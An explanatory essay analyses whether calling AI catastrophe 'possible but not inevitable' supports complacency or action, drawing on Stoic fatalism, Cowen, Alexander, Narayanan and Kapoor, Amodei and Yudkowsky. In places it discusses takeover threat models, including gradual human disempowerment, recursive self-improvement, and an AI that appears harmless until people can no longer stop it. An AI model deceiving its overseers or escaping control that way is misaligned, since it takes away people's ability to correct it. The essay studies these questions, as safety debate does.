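# "Possible but not inevitable" as an argument about AI catastrophe

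## What does it mean to call an AI catastrophe possible but not inevitable?

People on opposite sides of the argument over artificial intelligence (AI) call an AI catastrophe "possible but not inevitable". An AI catastrophe here means human extinction or a lasting loss of human control over the future, caused by AI. Some researchers fear that companies will build systems that outdo people at nearly everything and pursue goals nobody intended. Others worry more about people using such systems to make biological weapons or attack power grids. Sceptics think these fears go far beyond the evidence.

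The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, publicly resigned and accused both companies, which build some of the most capable AI models, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment (getting AI systems to want what people want), then estimated a more than 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade. Franzen (2026) reported both statements in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* but still advised readers not to worry, or at least to worry more about what people will do to each other with AI.

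Ten percent is far from certain, but people draw opposite lessons from that. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (May 2025), Vermeer responded to the belief that AI will one day kill everyone by saying that it "wouldn't be that easy", which is reassuring. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable" to argue that governments should regulate AI companies, whose current race Karpf thinks is a recipe for the worst outcomes. The newspaper column *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025) also calls for action in its title.

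A contingency claim is a claim that an outcome could happen and could also fail to happen. People use this kind of claim to argue for opposite conclusions, "relax" and "act", so it probably supports neither by itself, and each argument depends on some further premise.

### What "possible" can mean

An outcome is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, and physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of nature. A perpetual motion machine is logically possible but not physically possible. An outcome is epistemically possible if nothing we know rules it out, so even a logically impossible outcome can be epistemically possible. For all anyone knows, the googolth digit of pi is a 7, but if it is actually a 3, then a 7 was never logically possible.

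Pinker's sceptical essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) opens with a scene from *AI 2027*, a forecast that the blogger Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the scene, set in mid-2030, an AI system releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, and drones kill the survivors. A story like this can show that an AI catastrophe involves no contradiction and, if the technical details hold up, that it would break no law of nature. It can't show how likely a catastrophe is, because evidence for that has to come from how AI systems behave and how people respond to them. The same distinction between possibility and likelihood applies to objections about difficulty, such as Vermeer's, because something can be very hard to do and still be physically possible.

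Most people who call an AI catastrophe possible seem to mean that it is epistemically possible, which is to say that what we know doesn't rule it out. If somebody proved tomorrow that a certain way of training AI always yields safe systems, some catastrophes that are possible in this sense today would no longer be, even though the systems themselves would not have changed.

The contingency claim is very weak as a statement about probability. It means only that the probability of an AI catastrophe, *p*, satisfies 0 < *p* < 1, which is true whether *p* is 0.1% or 90%. A surgeon can truthfully call death "possible but not inevitable" both under a routine anaesthetic and in an operation that nine in ten patients do not survive.

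Published estimates of the risk vary widely. Pinker reports that Alexander puts the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, calling 10% within 20 years a reasonable number and, in another remark, putting the risk above 50%. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. These figures do not all measure the same thing (Hubinger's covers only extinction in the next ten years). But everyone who gave one could agree that catastrophe is possible but not inevitable, as could a sceptic who puts the risk at one in a thousand, so a person's agreement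 tells you almost nothing about how worried they are.

### Inevitable, very likely, determined

An outcome is inevitable if it will happen whatever anyone now does. People often use the word for outcomes that are only very likely, but this loses a distinction, because an estimate of likelihood already depends on how people are expected to behave. If a bath's taps are running and nobody is home, it will almost certainly overflow, but this isn't inevitable if a neighbour has a key and could turn the taps off in time.

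An outcome can be determined without being inevitable. Determinism is the view that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that comes later. An outcome is inevitable if it follows from every course of action open to people now. For it to be determined, the past need only fix which course they will in fact take, and the outcome need only follow from that one. Determinism by itself doesn't settle what would have happened if they had done something else.

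The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* (2002) defines fatalism as the view that we are powerless to do anything other than what we actually do, and lists three ways to argue for it, from logic, the existence of God and causal determinism. In arguments about AI, the word usually has a looser, more practical meaning, that people's choices make no difference to the outcome. Fatalism in this practical sense does not follow from determinism, and the flaw in that inference has been known since antiquity.

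The Stoics, a Greek philosophical school, believed that fate settles everything that happens. Their critics answered with what philosophers now call the idle argument, or the lazy argument. In Bailly's university notes on Stoicism it runs roughly as follows:

1. If it is your fate to recover from a disease, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is your fate not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
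3. One or the other is your fate.
4. So calling a doctor changes nothing.

As Bailly notes, the argument can be made about any future event and any effort, and its conclusion is always that the effort is superfluous.

Chrysippus, the third head of the school, replied that the call and the recovery may be fated together, so that you will recover because you will call the doctor. None of his books survives complete, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Stoicism, and we know the reply from later writers such as Cicero. Chrysippus is objecting to the phrase "whether or not" in step 1. The fact that you will recover does not imply that you would have recovered without the doctor. Cicero's example is Laius, the father of Oedipus. It may be settled that Laius will have this son, but it can hardly be settled that he will have him whether or not he sleeps with a woman.

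Keith Seddon, a modern scholar quoted in Classical Wisdom's *Fate and Free Will*, objects that the call was fated too, so it is hard to see how the patient exercised any free will in making it. That is a fair question about freedom, but it doesn't show that the call was useless, because a patient who needs the doctor and never calls still dies. However, *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) defends one later version of the argument as a sound objection to the Stoic position, while conceding that many of Alexander's other objections fail.

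Even if physics determines whether an AI catastrophe will happen, the outcome still depends on what engineers test, what executives release and what legislatures require. Anyone who claims that these choices don't matter has to show that catastrophe would follow from every course of action still open. That is a very strong empirical claim about AI, and determinism doesn't support it.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, calls the idea of inevitable doom "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". That it is self-fulfilling is a reason to think it false. If giving up would help bring about doom, then not giving up might help prevent it, in which case doom was not inevitable.

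Calling an outcome "avoidable" claims more than calling it "not inevitable", because it means that some person or group can prevent it. A comet strike that may or may not happen is not inevitable, but it is not avoidable either if nobody can deflect the comet. A claim that an outcome is avoidable should also specify who can prevent it. An AI catastrophe might be avoidable for the American and Chinese governments acting together, but not for either of them alone or for any single company. Someone who says "we can still prevent this" may be right about humanity even if nobody in the room can prevent it.

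### Will anyone build it, and what happens if they do?

Debaters also confuse whether people will build AI far more capable than themselves with whether catastrophe would follow if they did. Amodei rejects the idea that doom is inevitable, but in the same essay he describes humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable". These claims are consistent because powerful AI could arrive without causing a catastrophe.

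Let *B* be the event that somebody builds such systems and *C* the event of catastrophe. Leaving aside catastrophes that weaker AI might cause,

P(*C*) = P(*B*) × P(*C* | *B*),

where the last term is the probability of catastrophe given *B*. Somebody who puts building at 90%, and catastrophe given building at 10%, arrives at 9%. Swap the two figures and the answer is still 9%. Yet these two people would probably spend their money quite differently, one on making the systems safe and the other on keeping anyone from building them.

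It also matters which of the two factors people can change, and four well-known positions differ on this. *The future of AI is already written* (2025), by Mechanize founders Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, argues that AI able to do every job will come regardless of what anyone chooses. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that stopping is not feasible but that the size of the risk is not fixed. *The Problem*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) with Bensinger and colleagues, predicts extinction if anyone builds superintelligence (AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities) with anything like present methods. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, compares AI to electricity and the internet.

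| | If someone builds it, the result is more or less settled | If someone builds it, the result depends on choices |
|---|---|---|
| **People cannot stop the building** | Barnett and colleagues: full automation is coming, and it will be good | Amodei: with the right choices the risks can become very small |
| **People can stop or redirect the building** | Yudkowsky and Soares, with Bensinger and colleagues: disaster is nearly certain, so governments must step in first | Narayanan and Kapoor: people and institutions shape both the technology and its effects |

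The table slightly oversimplifies these positions. Amodei says AI development cannot be stopped, not that it cannot be slowed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for pacing, or deliberately slowing the rate at which AI capabilities improve without halting development. Barnett and colleagues likewise accept that societies can delay a technology, so they consider full automation inevitable but don't say when it will come. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the question at the head of the table, because they reject the picture of AI as something like a separate, superintelligent species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add that "normal" does not mean predictable. In September 2026, they rejected both the fatalism they see among AI safety researchers and the dismissiveness they see in cybersecurity, according to The News International's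 *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026).

Nobody in the table thinks that an AI catastrophe is inevitable. This is in tension with *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025), which found determinism in every camp of the AI debate it examined. It analyses one manifesto-like text from each of three camps: MIRI's *The Problem*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on present harms to marginalised communities. Among other things, the paper asks whether each text depicts AI's development as inevitable or leaves room for human agency.

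Oldenburg and Papyshev read MIRI as "explicitly fatalistic" because it treats doom as virtually certain unless governments act fast. They see in Andreessen a faith that free markets and technology lead to prosperity as long as regulators stay out of the way. DAIR rejects determinism and treats refusing to build as a legitimate choice, but they see determinism there too, since DAIR expects AI to entrench existing inequalities unless communities resist. In their reading, all three assume that the future is "inevitable and predetermined" unless people adopt the remedy each proposes.

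But an outcome that will come about unless somebody acts is not inevitable, just as Chrysippus's patient, who will die if nobody calls the doctor, is not fated to die. Bensinger and colleagues list among their key points that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe, which contradicts fatalism. Within the limits of their own close reading of three texts, Oldenburg and Papyshev do establish the narrower but still useful point that each camp recognises very few actions that would change the outcome, and that these are the actions it already favours. A reader can doubt that only a global halt would work without supposing that MIRI denies human agency.

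Oldenburg and Papyshev stretch "determinism" further when they turn to governments. They find it in the European Union's AI Act, because the law sorts AI systems into risk classes ahead of time and so presumes that officials can identify the risks in advance. But predicting risks doesn't require determinism, just as a casino can forecast its yearly takings without believing that anything fixes the next spin of the wheel. They propose governing by experiment, with pilot programmes, public records of harm and rules that officials revise as evidence comes in. They acknowledge the objection that after a catastrophe there may be no second chance to revise anything. They answer that most AI failures so far have been gradual and visible, so regulators can learn from them as nuclear regulators learned from accidents and near misses, but they leave open whether that comparison holds. If it does not,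 people could avoid an AI catastrophe only by acting before they have seen one.

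## Does "it need not happen" give a reason to worry less?

People rarely conclude that there is little to worry about just because an AI catastrophe need not happen. They usually add that catastrophe is only one of countless possible futures, that people will see the danger and correct course, or that nobody has shown how a catastrophe would happen. Able people have defended each of these reasons, but the conclusion does not follow from any of them.

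### One future among countless others

The economist Tyler Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a radically new technology.
2. So every particular story about where AI leads, including the stories that end in extinction, is a distant possibility.
3. So the extinction stories should not impress us more than the others do.

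Cowen takes the first premise from history. When printing began, nobody had any real idea what it would bring, and Cowen counts both the scientific revolution and the writings of Lenin and Hitler among its results. Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism", and suspects that people who argue at length about AI risk talk themselves into pessimism, because it is easier to describe how a society falls apart than how it holds together.

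Scott Alexander answered Tyler Cowen, of the blog Marginal Revolution (MR), in the Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea how something will go, it will be fine. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what it would do when it arrived, and hardly anyone would find that uncertainty comforting.

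Perhaps Cowen means that extinction is one of a hundred possible outcomes, and so has a 1% chance. Alexander points out that the same reasoning applies to the starship. The aliens may be scientists, missionaries or traders in need of uranium, and thinking up another hundred stories would, by this reasoning, halve the chance that they kill us. But the stories are neither equally likely nor equally specific. "AI causes human extinction" covers many different stories, and it can be likely even if each of them is unlikely. Similarly, the chance that a bridge player is dealt any particular hand of thirteen cards is about 1 in 635 billion, yet about 70% of hands contain an ace.

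Cowen may instead mean that inventions have almost never killed everybody, so we should assume that AI won't either. Alexander replies that one could equally count the dozen or so times a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier human ancestor, and estimate the risk at near 100%. Cowen gives no argument for choosing the first comparison over the second, and he needs one.

The first premise is also narrower than it looks. *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that engineers can predict that a reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to civilisation. Some arguments for AI catastrophe are similar, in that they concern what a certain way of training a system tends to produce. These arguments may be wrong, but the history of the printing press doesn't refute them.

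Cowen is right, though, that uncertainty isn't evidence of danger either. Alexander writes that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% probability, but this rule has the same problem as counting scenarios. If it is applied to "AI kills everyone", "AI leaves people alive but powerless" and "people stay in charge", the probabilities add up to 150%. Alexander's estimate for extinction at the time, 33%, can't come from uncertainty alone, and Alexander says that anyone with a number other than 50% has to make a specific case for it.

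Cowen doesn't quite conclude "Therefore, it'll be fine" either. Cowen supports work on making AI safe and has paid for some of it, and advises us to "take the plunge" after comparing that with the alternatives. Cowen thinks a long period of slow technological change and American dominance is ending anyway, so nobody can choose to stay put, and if America holds back it may get a Chinese version of the same problem. This serious argument depends on predictions about China, about international cooperation (Cowen sees no prospect of any) and about AI itself, whose benefits Cowen expects to "considerably outweigh" the harms. A radical agnostic isn't entitled to those predictions, because someone who holds that nobody can foresee even the medium-term results of AI can't also predict that they will be good on balance.

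In a newspaper column, Cowen (2023) asked AI pessimists whether they had changed their investments to match their beliefs. They almost always said no. Perhaps they believe less firmly than they claim, or perhaps, as Cowen more kindly suggests, sensible people don't rethink every decision from first principles. Either way, we learn something about pessimists but very little about AI.

### People will correct course

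Another argument accepts that the danger may be real:

1. People are able to prevent an AI catastrophe.
2. People generally prevent disasters that they can see coming and are able to prevent.
3. So people will prevent this one.

The argument for worrying less assumes that people can avoid an AI catastrophe and that they probably will. Saying that a catastrophe is "not inevitable" doesn't establish the first assumption, because "not inevitable" doesn't mean "avoidable". The second also needs a good deal of support, since people often fail to prevent avoidable harm. Most road deaths are avoidable, yet more than a million people die on the roads every year.

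The best support comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They base their comparison of AI with electricity on a causal account in which researchers invent a method, companies build products from it, people learn to use the products, and organisations slowly rearrange themselves and their rules around them. They expect the whole process to take decades. In the September 2025 restatement of their thesis, they say that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it, so individuals, firms and governments have many points at which to intervene. As evidence that access is not the same as use, they report that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. They also think that people can keep AI systems under control without first solving alignment, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly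 hard".

Slow adoption helps much more against some dangers than others. Kapoor and Narayanan noted in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Against misuse they rely on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, and engineers improved browsers, operating systems and the way they distributed fixes. Governments didn't ration computers. For a while, though, attackers had the advantage, and fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading online shops.

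This position is much less comforting than "people will sort it out". Kapoor and Narayanan write that they don't expect the transition to be smooth by default, that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and that the American government's record on resilience is underwhelming. About a year earlier, in slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan had summed up readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track."

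A condition on their position has also become more prominent. In the 2025 restatement, they applied the thesis even to AI systems that improve themselves, but conceded in a footnote that it was more likely to be wrong if anyone built such systems. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) was defending the framework as correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. Narayanan was not greatly worried about this, on the grounds that the main limits on what AI can do in the world lie outside the AI. Then, in a September 2026 note posted under the name aisnakeoil, Narayanan argued that people will stay in control as long as AI research still needs them at enough points, but that this balance "can break" in a fully closed loop, and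 recommended that loop as a target for regulation. In October, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), Narayanan was still arguing that past technologies provide a road map for AI.

So even the most careful defenders of correction think it depends on keeping people in the loop, and companies could get that choice wrong. They may also make it out of public view, because a company can use a new system for its own research before anyone outside has heard of it. In that case, the usually long process from invention to adoption is very short. Narayanan also agreed, in the Capitalisn't interview *What Everyone's Getting Wrong About AI with Arvind Narayanan*, that a race with China could overcome the factors that usually slow deployment.

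"AI as Normal Technology", published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes what its authors think is the "median outcome" and gives no probabilities. A reassuring median is compatible with a large risk. In one round of Russian roulette, for example, the median outcome is that nobody gets hurt. The essay is also, by its own account, partly a prescription. It sets out how people should treat AI if they want the good outcome, so a reader can't assume that outcome will happen if people don't follow the prescription.

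Another defence of the second premise is that people may resist. Several recent papers describe a gradual catastrophe in which people hand over jobs and decisions to AI until they no longer run their own institutions. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, examines two of these papers, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, and finds that nearly every feedback loop in them makes matters worse. Hardly anyone in these scenarios organises against what is happening. Jedlička thinks this is implausible, given that English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers did the same in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. People may resist before the technology arrives because they expect it, so predicting an AI takeover could help prevent it. Jedlička calls a reaction strong enough to redirect AI development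 a "social singularity".

This is a good objection to how smoothly the stories unfold, but resistance prevents a catastrophe only if it succeeds. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect. A failed revolt can also strengthen the order it attacks. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, and expect security forces equipped with AI to contain it. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If AI systems can do both the work and the policing, people lose much of the power that made earlier resistance effective, which is the loss the gradual stories describe. Jedlička doesn't claim that opposition makes us safe, and warns against survivorship bias, since societies that have often escaped technological traps may not be as lucky with systems cleverer than themselves.

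Past corrections usually had some combination of a clear warning, damage that people could see and survive, and time to act. The internet worms provided all three. With AI, time may be the scarcest. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei contrasts slow political institutions with AI, which four years earlier could hardly produce a sensible line of code and now writes most of the software at the big AI companies. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* uses this speed to criticize Amodei's own proposal to start with transparency laws and let the evidence they produce guide stricter ones. If powerful AI is one or two years away, as Amodei estimated, there may not be time to pass the stricter laws.

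The Y2K repairs show that people can act before the damage arrives. For decades programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so at the start of 2000 much software would treat the year as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and rewriting the code. They didn't wait for a disaster because engineers could trigger the failure themselves by setting a computer's clock forward, and they knew exactly when the real one would come. Nobody knows when an AI catastrophe would come, and nobody has an equivalent test to show how a system far more capable than today's will behave.

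When the day came, very little broke, and many people decided that the scare had been a fraud. This is an example of the preparedness paradox. The better people respond to a warning, the more it looks like a false alarm. Suppose you thought it 50% likely that the bug was a serious threat. If it was, the repairs gave a 95% chance of a quiet New Year, and if it wasn't, the New Year would have been quiet anyway. After a quiet New Year, you should still think it about 49% likely that the threat was serious, so you have learned almost nothing. But if nobody had repaired anything, and a serious bug would have left only a 10% chance of a quiet New Year, the same outcome should lower your estimate to about 9%.

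This is why the countries that did little about Y2K are useful comparisons. Italy and South Korea spent much less than the United States and also had few problems, which sceptics count as evidence that the alarm was exaggerated. Defenders of the repairs answer that these countries relied less on old software and received much of their corrected software from abroad. Both sides are using relevant evidence, unlike someone who calls Y2K a panic over nothing merely because nothing happened.

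A warning can also look false because it came early. In an essay on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), Alexander describes a cautious person who starts warning early about an event whose timing is unknown. The person is wrong again and again, and people have stopped listening by the time the event happens. The lack of a disaster after the last few AI models is therefore weak evidence about much stronger ones, although it does count against anyone who predicted that those particular models would be disastrous.

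The record of corrections is an odd reason to worry less. The engineers who fixed the Y2K bug were worried about it, and so are the protesters in Jedlička's account. If everybody worried less because they expected others to fix problems, fewer people would work on fixing them.

### Nobody has shown how it would happen

The remaining argument concerns the mechanism:

1. Nobody has described a realistic path from present AI to human extinction.
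2. A danger with no realistic path to it is very unlikely.
3. So extinction by AI is very unlikely, and it should not be a high priority.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers made this case in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema in 2023. Many leading figures in the field had recently signed a statement calling the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority. The four researchers accept that a superintelligent AI could conceivably wipe us out. But they write that one species drives another extinct by competing for resources, by hunting, or by altering the climate or habitat, and that AI was doing none of these. They also argue that greater intelligence isn't the deciding factor, since the spread of plants in the Late Devonian helped to kill off many animals that were presumably more intelligent.

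AI also depends on people for electricity, chips and cables. It could do without us only if everything from mining to chip-making were automated, and each large step towards that would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene. Attention is also finite, and Richards and colleagues would rather governments dealt with surveillance, manipulation and lost jobs. They compare the call to prioritise extinction risk with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell makes it rational to believe in God, but they still support some research on the extreme risks.

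Critics answered that the dependence was temporary. Companies and states have commercial and military reasons to hand more of their infrastructure to AI, and a system that was planning to get rid of people would have good reason to appear harmless until they could no longer stop it. The comparison with Pascal works only if the probability is tiny, which is the point in dispute. Dependence on people also does not protect against the other kind of AI catastrophe, a lasting loss of human control. Richards and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence would preserve us because we would be as essential to it as oxygen-producing plants are to us, but it could preserve us and still give us no say in its decisions, just as we preserve plants without giving them any say in ours.

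Not knowing of a mechanism for catastrophe should reassure us only to the extent that we would expect to know of one if it existed. In his reply to Cowen, Alexander recalls doctors who said early in the coronavirus outbreak that there was no evidence of spread between humans, when nobody had yet studied the question. A careful search that found nothing would have been much more reassuring. With a superintelligence, even a careful search may not be enough. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can't say which moves will lose the game, but can be fairly sure of losing. But "it would find a way" could support a fear of almost anything. The beginner knows that the grandmaster is much stronger and is trying to win. Someone who applies the analogy to AI needs separate evidence that future systems will be that capable and will have goals that conflict with ours.

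By late 2026 the evidence of AI's capability had become much stronger. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that in 2022 a group of forecasters with excellent records gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and that AI did so in July of that year. In 2026 AI systems found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams leans towards the sceptics but says that none of their arguments is decisive. Williams thinks these arguments show at most that change will be slower and smaller than the pessimists expect, not that it will go in a different direction.

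The Noema essay placed the danger at the end of a long process of automating mines and factories, but much of the debate about mechanism now concerns a shorter one, in which AI speeds up AI research itself. Williams cites an assessment by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, probably mostly because of AI. A company can speed up its research a great deal this way before any mine runs itself, so the checkpoints that Richards and colleagues listed could come too late. In a September note, Narayanan disputes the next step, pointing out that handing tasks to AI is not the same as automating the whole research process, let alone setting off an intelligence explosion. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, suspects that people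 have been arguing over the wrong question.

*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, treats biological attack as the most concrete catastrophic risk. It requires neither superintelligence nor rogue AI, because a person supplies the intention and AI supplies some of the expertise. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the attacker must still obtain materials, use specialised equipment and have practical skills that are hard to put into words, and that governments can make each of these harder. Such an attack could also kill enormous numbers of people without causing extinction. But the two sides are arguing about how hard the steps of a specific mechanism are.

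Each argument needs a premise that "it need not happen" doesn't supply. Cowen's conclusion follows only if the catastrophic futures, taken together, are improbable, and showing that requires the kind of estimate a radical agnostic declines to give. The argument from correction requires the people able to prevent a catastrophe to recognise it in time and act, even if acting means losing money or a lead over their rivals. The lack of a known mechanism is reassuring only if we would probably find any real path to catastrophe before an AI system, or somebody using one, followed it.

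## Does "it need not happen" give a reason to act?

Whether an action against a danger is worth taking depends on how much it would lower the probability, and only indirectly on the probability itself. Let *p* be the probability of an AI catastrophe if things go on as they are, *p′* the probability if a person or group takes the action, and *L* the loss a catastrophe would bring. The action's expected benefit is (*p* − *p′*) × *L*, and the action is worth taking if this benefit outweighs its downsides.

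Suppose one action cuts a 90% risk to 89.9%, and another cuts a 5% risk to 3%. The first addresses a danger that is eighteen times as likely, but the second does twenty times as much good because it removes 2 percentage points of risk rather than 0.1.

No action can remove more risk than there is, so someone who puts *p* at 0.1% can expect any policy to reduce the risk by at most 0.1 percentage points. But even if the risk is high, there may be no action that reduces it. A low estimate may also depend on work that people are already doing. For example, airliners rarely crash partly because mechanics inspect them, so the low risk of a crash is not a reason to stop the inspections.

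People don't naturally value equal reductions in risk equally. In a puzzle by the economist Richard Zeckhauser, you must play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver but can pay to remove one bullet. Most people would pay much more to go from one bullet to none than from four to three, although both reduce the chance of death by about 17 percentage points. If anything, you should pay more when there are four, because you are less likely to survive and have a use for the money. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is very likely may similarly undervalue a policy that would reduce the risk but leave catastrophe likely.

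If a catastrophe were inevitable, *p* and *p′* would both be 1 for every possible action, and no action could prevent it. "It need not happen" therefore removes one excuse for doing nothing, but we can't infer from it which action lowers the probability, by how much, or who could take that action.

### The same premise behind different plans

Amodei recalls people talking about building AI as if it meant rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Amodei disagreed, because the chance depends on what people do. Safeguards and testing affect whether a model helps somebody make a biological weapon. Careful training, tools for looking inside the model and a willingness to hold it back affect whether people lose control of it. So the question was how to build AI as well as whether to build it, and Amodei's answer was to help found a company that would build it carefully.

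It is hard to deny that the odds of catastrophe can change, but a careful company lowers them only if its good influence outweighs the harm it does by joining the field. Amodei's case for the good influence is the "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy a responsible company's methods to compete for staff and customers. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. Amodei also concedes that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Amodei rightly makes the comparison with a world where Anthropic didn't exist, but nobody can observe that world, and stories about recruits are evidence only about the good influence. A critic could agree that the odds aren't fixed and still think that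 Anthropic has made them worse.

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that building superhuman AI would kill everyone, but they leave open whether anyone will build it and conclude that no one should.

Critics sometimes treat the book's conditional warning as a forecast. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, describes the book as one of two works claiming that superintelligence will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. If governments banned superintelligence next year, that forecast would probably be wrong, but the warning could still be correct.

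The International AI Safety Report, which a large panel of experts writes for governments, takes a third approach. Its 2024 interim edition said that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable and that much depends on what societies and governments choose. When the 2026 edition came out, its chair, Yoshua Bengio, said in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* that it should give decision-makers the evidence to "steer AI" towards a safe future. But the 2026 edition makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* notes. This is consistent, because people can agree that choices matter without knowing which choice is best.

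The choice between building carefully and stopping depends partly on arithmetic. The total risk is roughly the chance that somebody builds superintelligence times the chance of catastrophe if they do, so lowering either factor helps in proportion to the size of the other. Two people might both put the chance that somebody builds it at 90% and agree about what two policies would achieve, but disagree about how dangerous it would be. The table shows how many percentage points each policy takes off the total risk.

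| | Catastrophe is 10% likely if somebody builds it | Catastrophe is 95% likely if somebody builds it |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety work** takes 5 points off the chance of catastrophe if somebody builds it | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| **A treaty** takes 20 points off the chance that somebody builds it | 2 | 19 |

The first person should prefer the safety work and the second the treaty, even before they consider costs. In practice, they would also disagree about the left-hand column. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that safety work can achieve much in the time available, and Amodei thinks that stopping is infeasible. Amodei adds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building it if the company ever stopped believing that safe development was possible.

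Regulation can affect both factors. A testing requirement can make systems safer, and a limit on training can delay or prevent the most dangerous ones. That may be why people who disagree about stopping can support some of the same laws, and Amodei has proposed legislation too. But the fact that the outcome is not settled isn't enough to justify any of these plans. Justifying one also requires estimates of what a particular group can change and what else would happen if it tried.

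### Tiny chances of vast harm

The measure multiplies a change in probability by a loss, so a large enough loss can make up for a very small change. In a 2013 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that the Earth could support at least 10<sup>16</sup> future human lives. By that estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would save 100 million lives on average. Almost any project could claim an effect that small, and nobody could check the claim.

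Yudkowsky named the general problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back far more the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the offer, eventually claiming magical powers. Pascal hands over the wallet once the reward, multiplied by the tiny probability he gives to receiving it, is worth more than the wallet. If reasoning about AI catastrophe works like this, it would justify giving up almost anything on very little evidence.

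People follow a more modest principle when they buy fire insurance: the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before it deserves attention. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper, relies on this principle, as its title suggests, to defend taking existential risks from AI seriously against a *Nature* editorial that had called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The mugging shows that the principle needs a limit, because otherwise a bad enough outcome would deserve attention however unlikely it was.

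Defenders of work on AI risk usually reply that the chance isn't tiny. Hubinger estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, and recommending surgery for a condition that kills one patient in ten isn't considered a Pascal's mugging. This is a good reply to the objection that the danger is too unlikely to matter, but only a partial reply to the original problem, because the reason to act depends on how much the action changes the probability. A catastrophe could be 10% likely while a particular donation reduces that probability by only a billionth of a percentage point.

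It also matters how the small number arises. If ten thousand people together cut the risk by 1 percentage point, each cuts it by a ten-thousandth of a point on average. That is very different from joining a scheme that will almost certainly achieve nothing, whoever joins it. A government deciding whether to pass a law that would cut the risk from 5% to 3% is even further from Pascal's position. The mugging is therefore most troubling for speculative projects that have little to support them except the size of the future.

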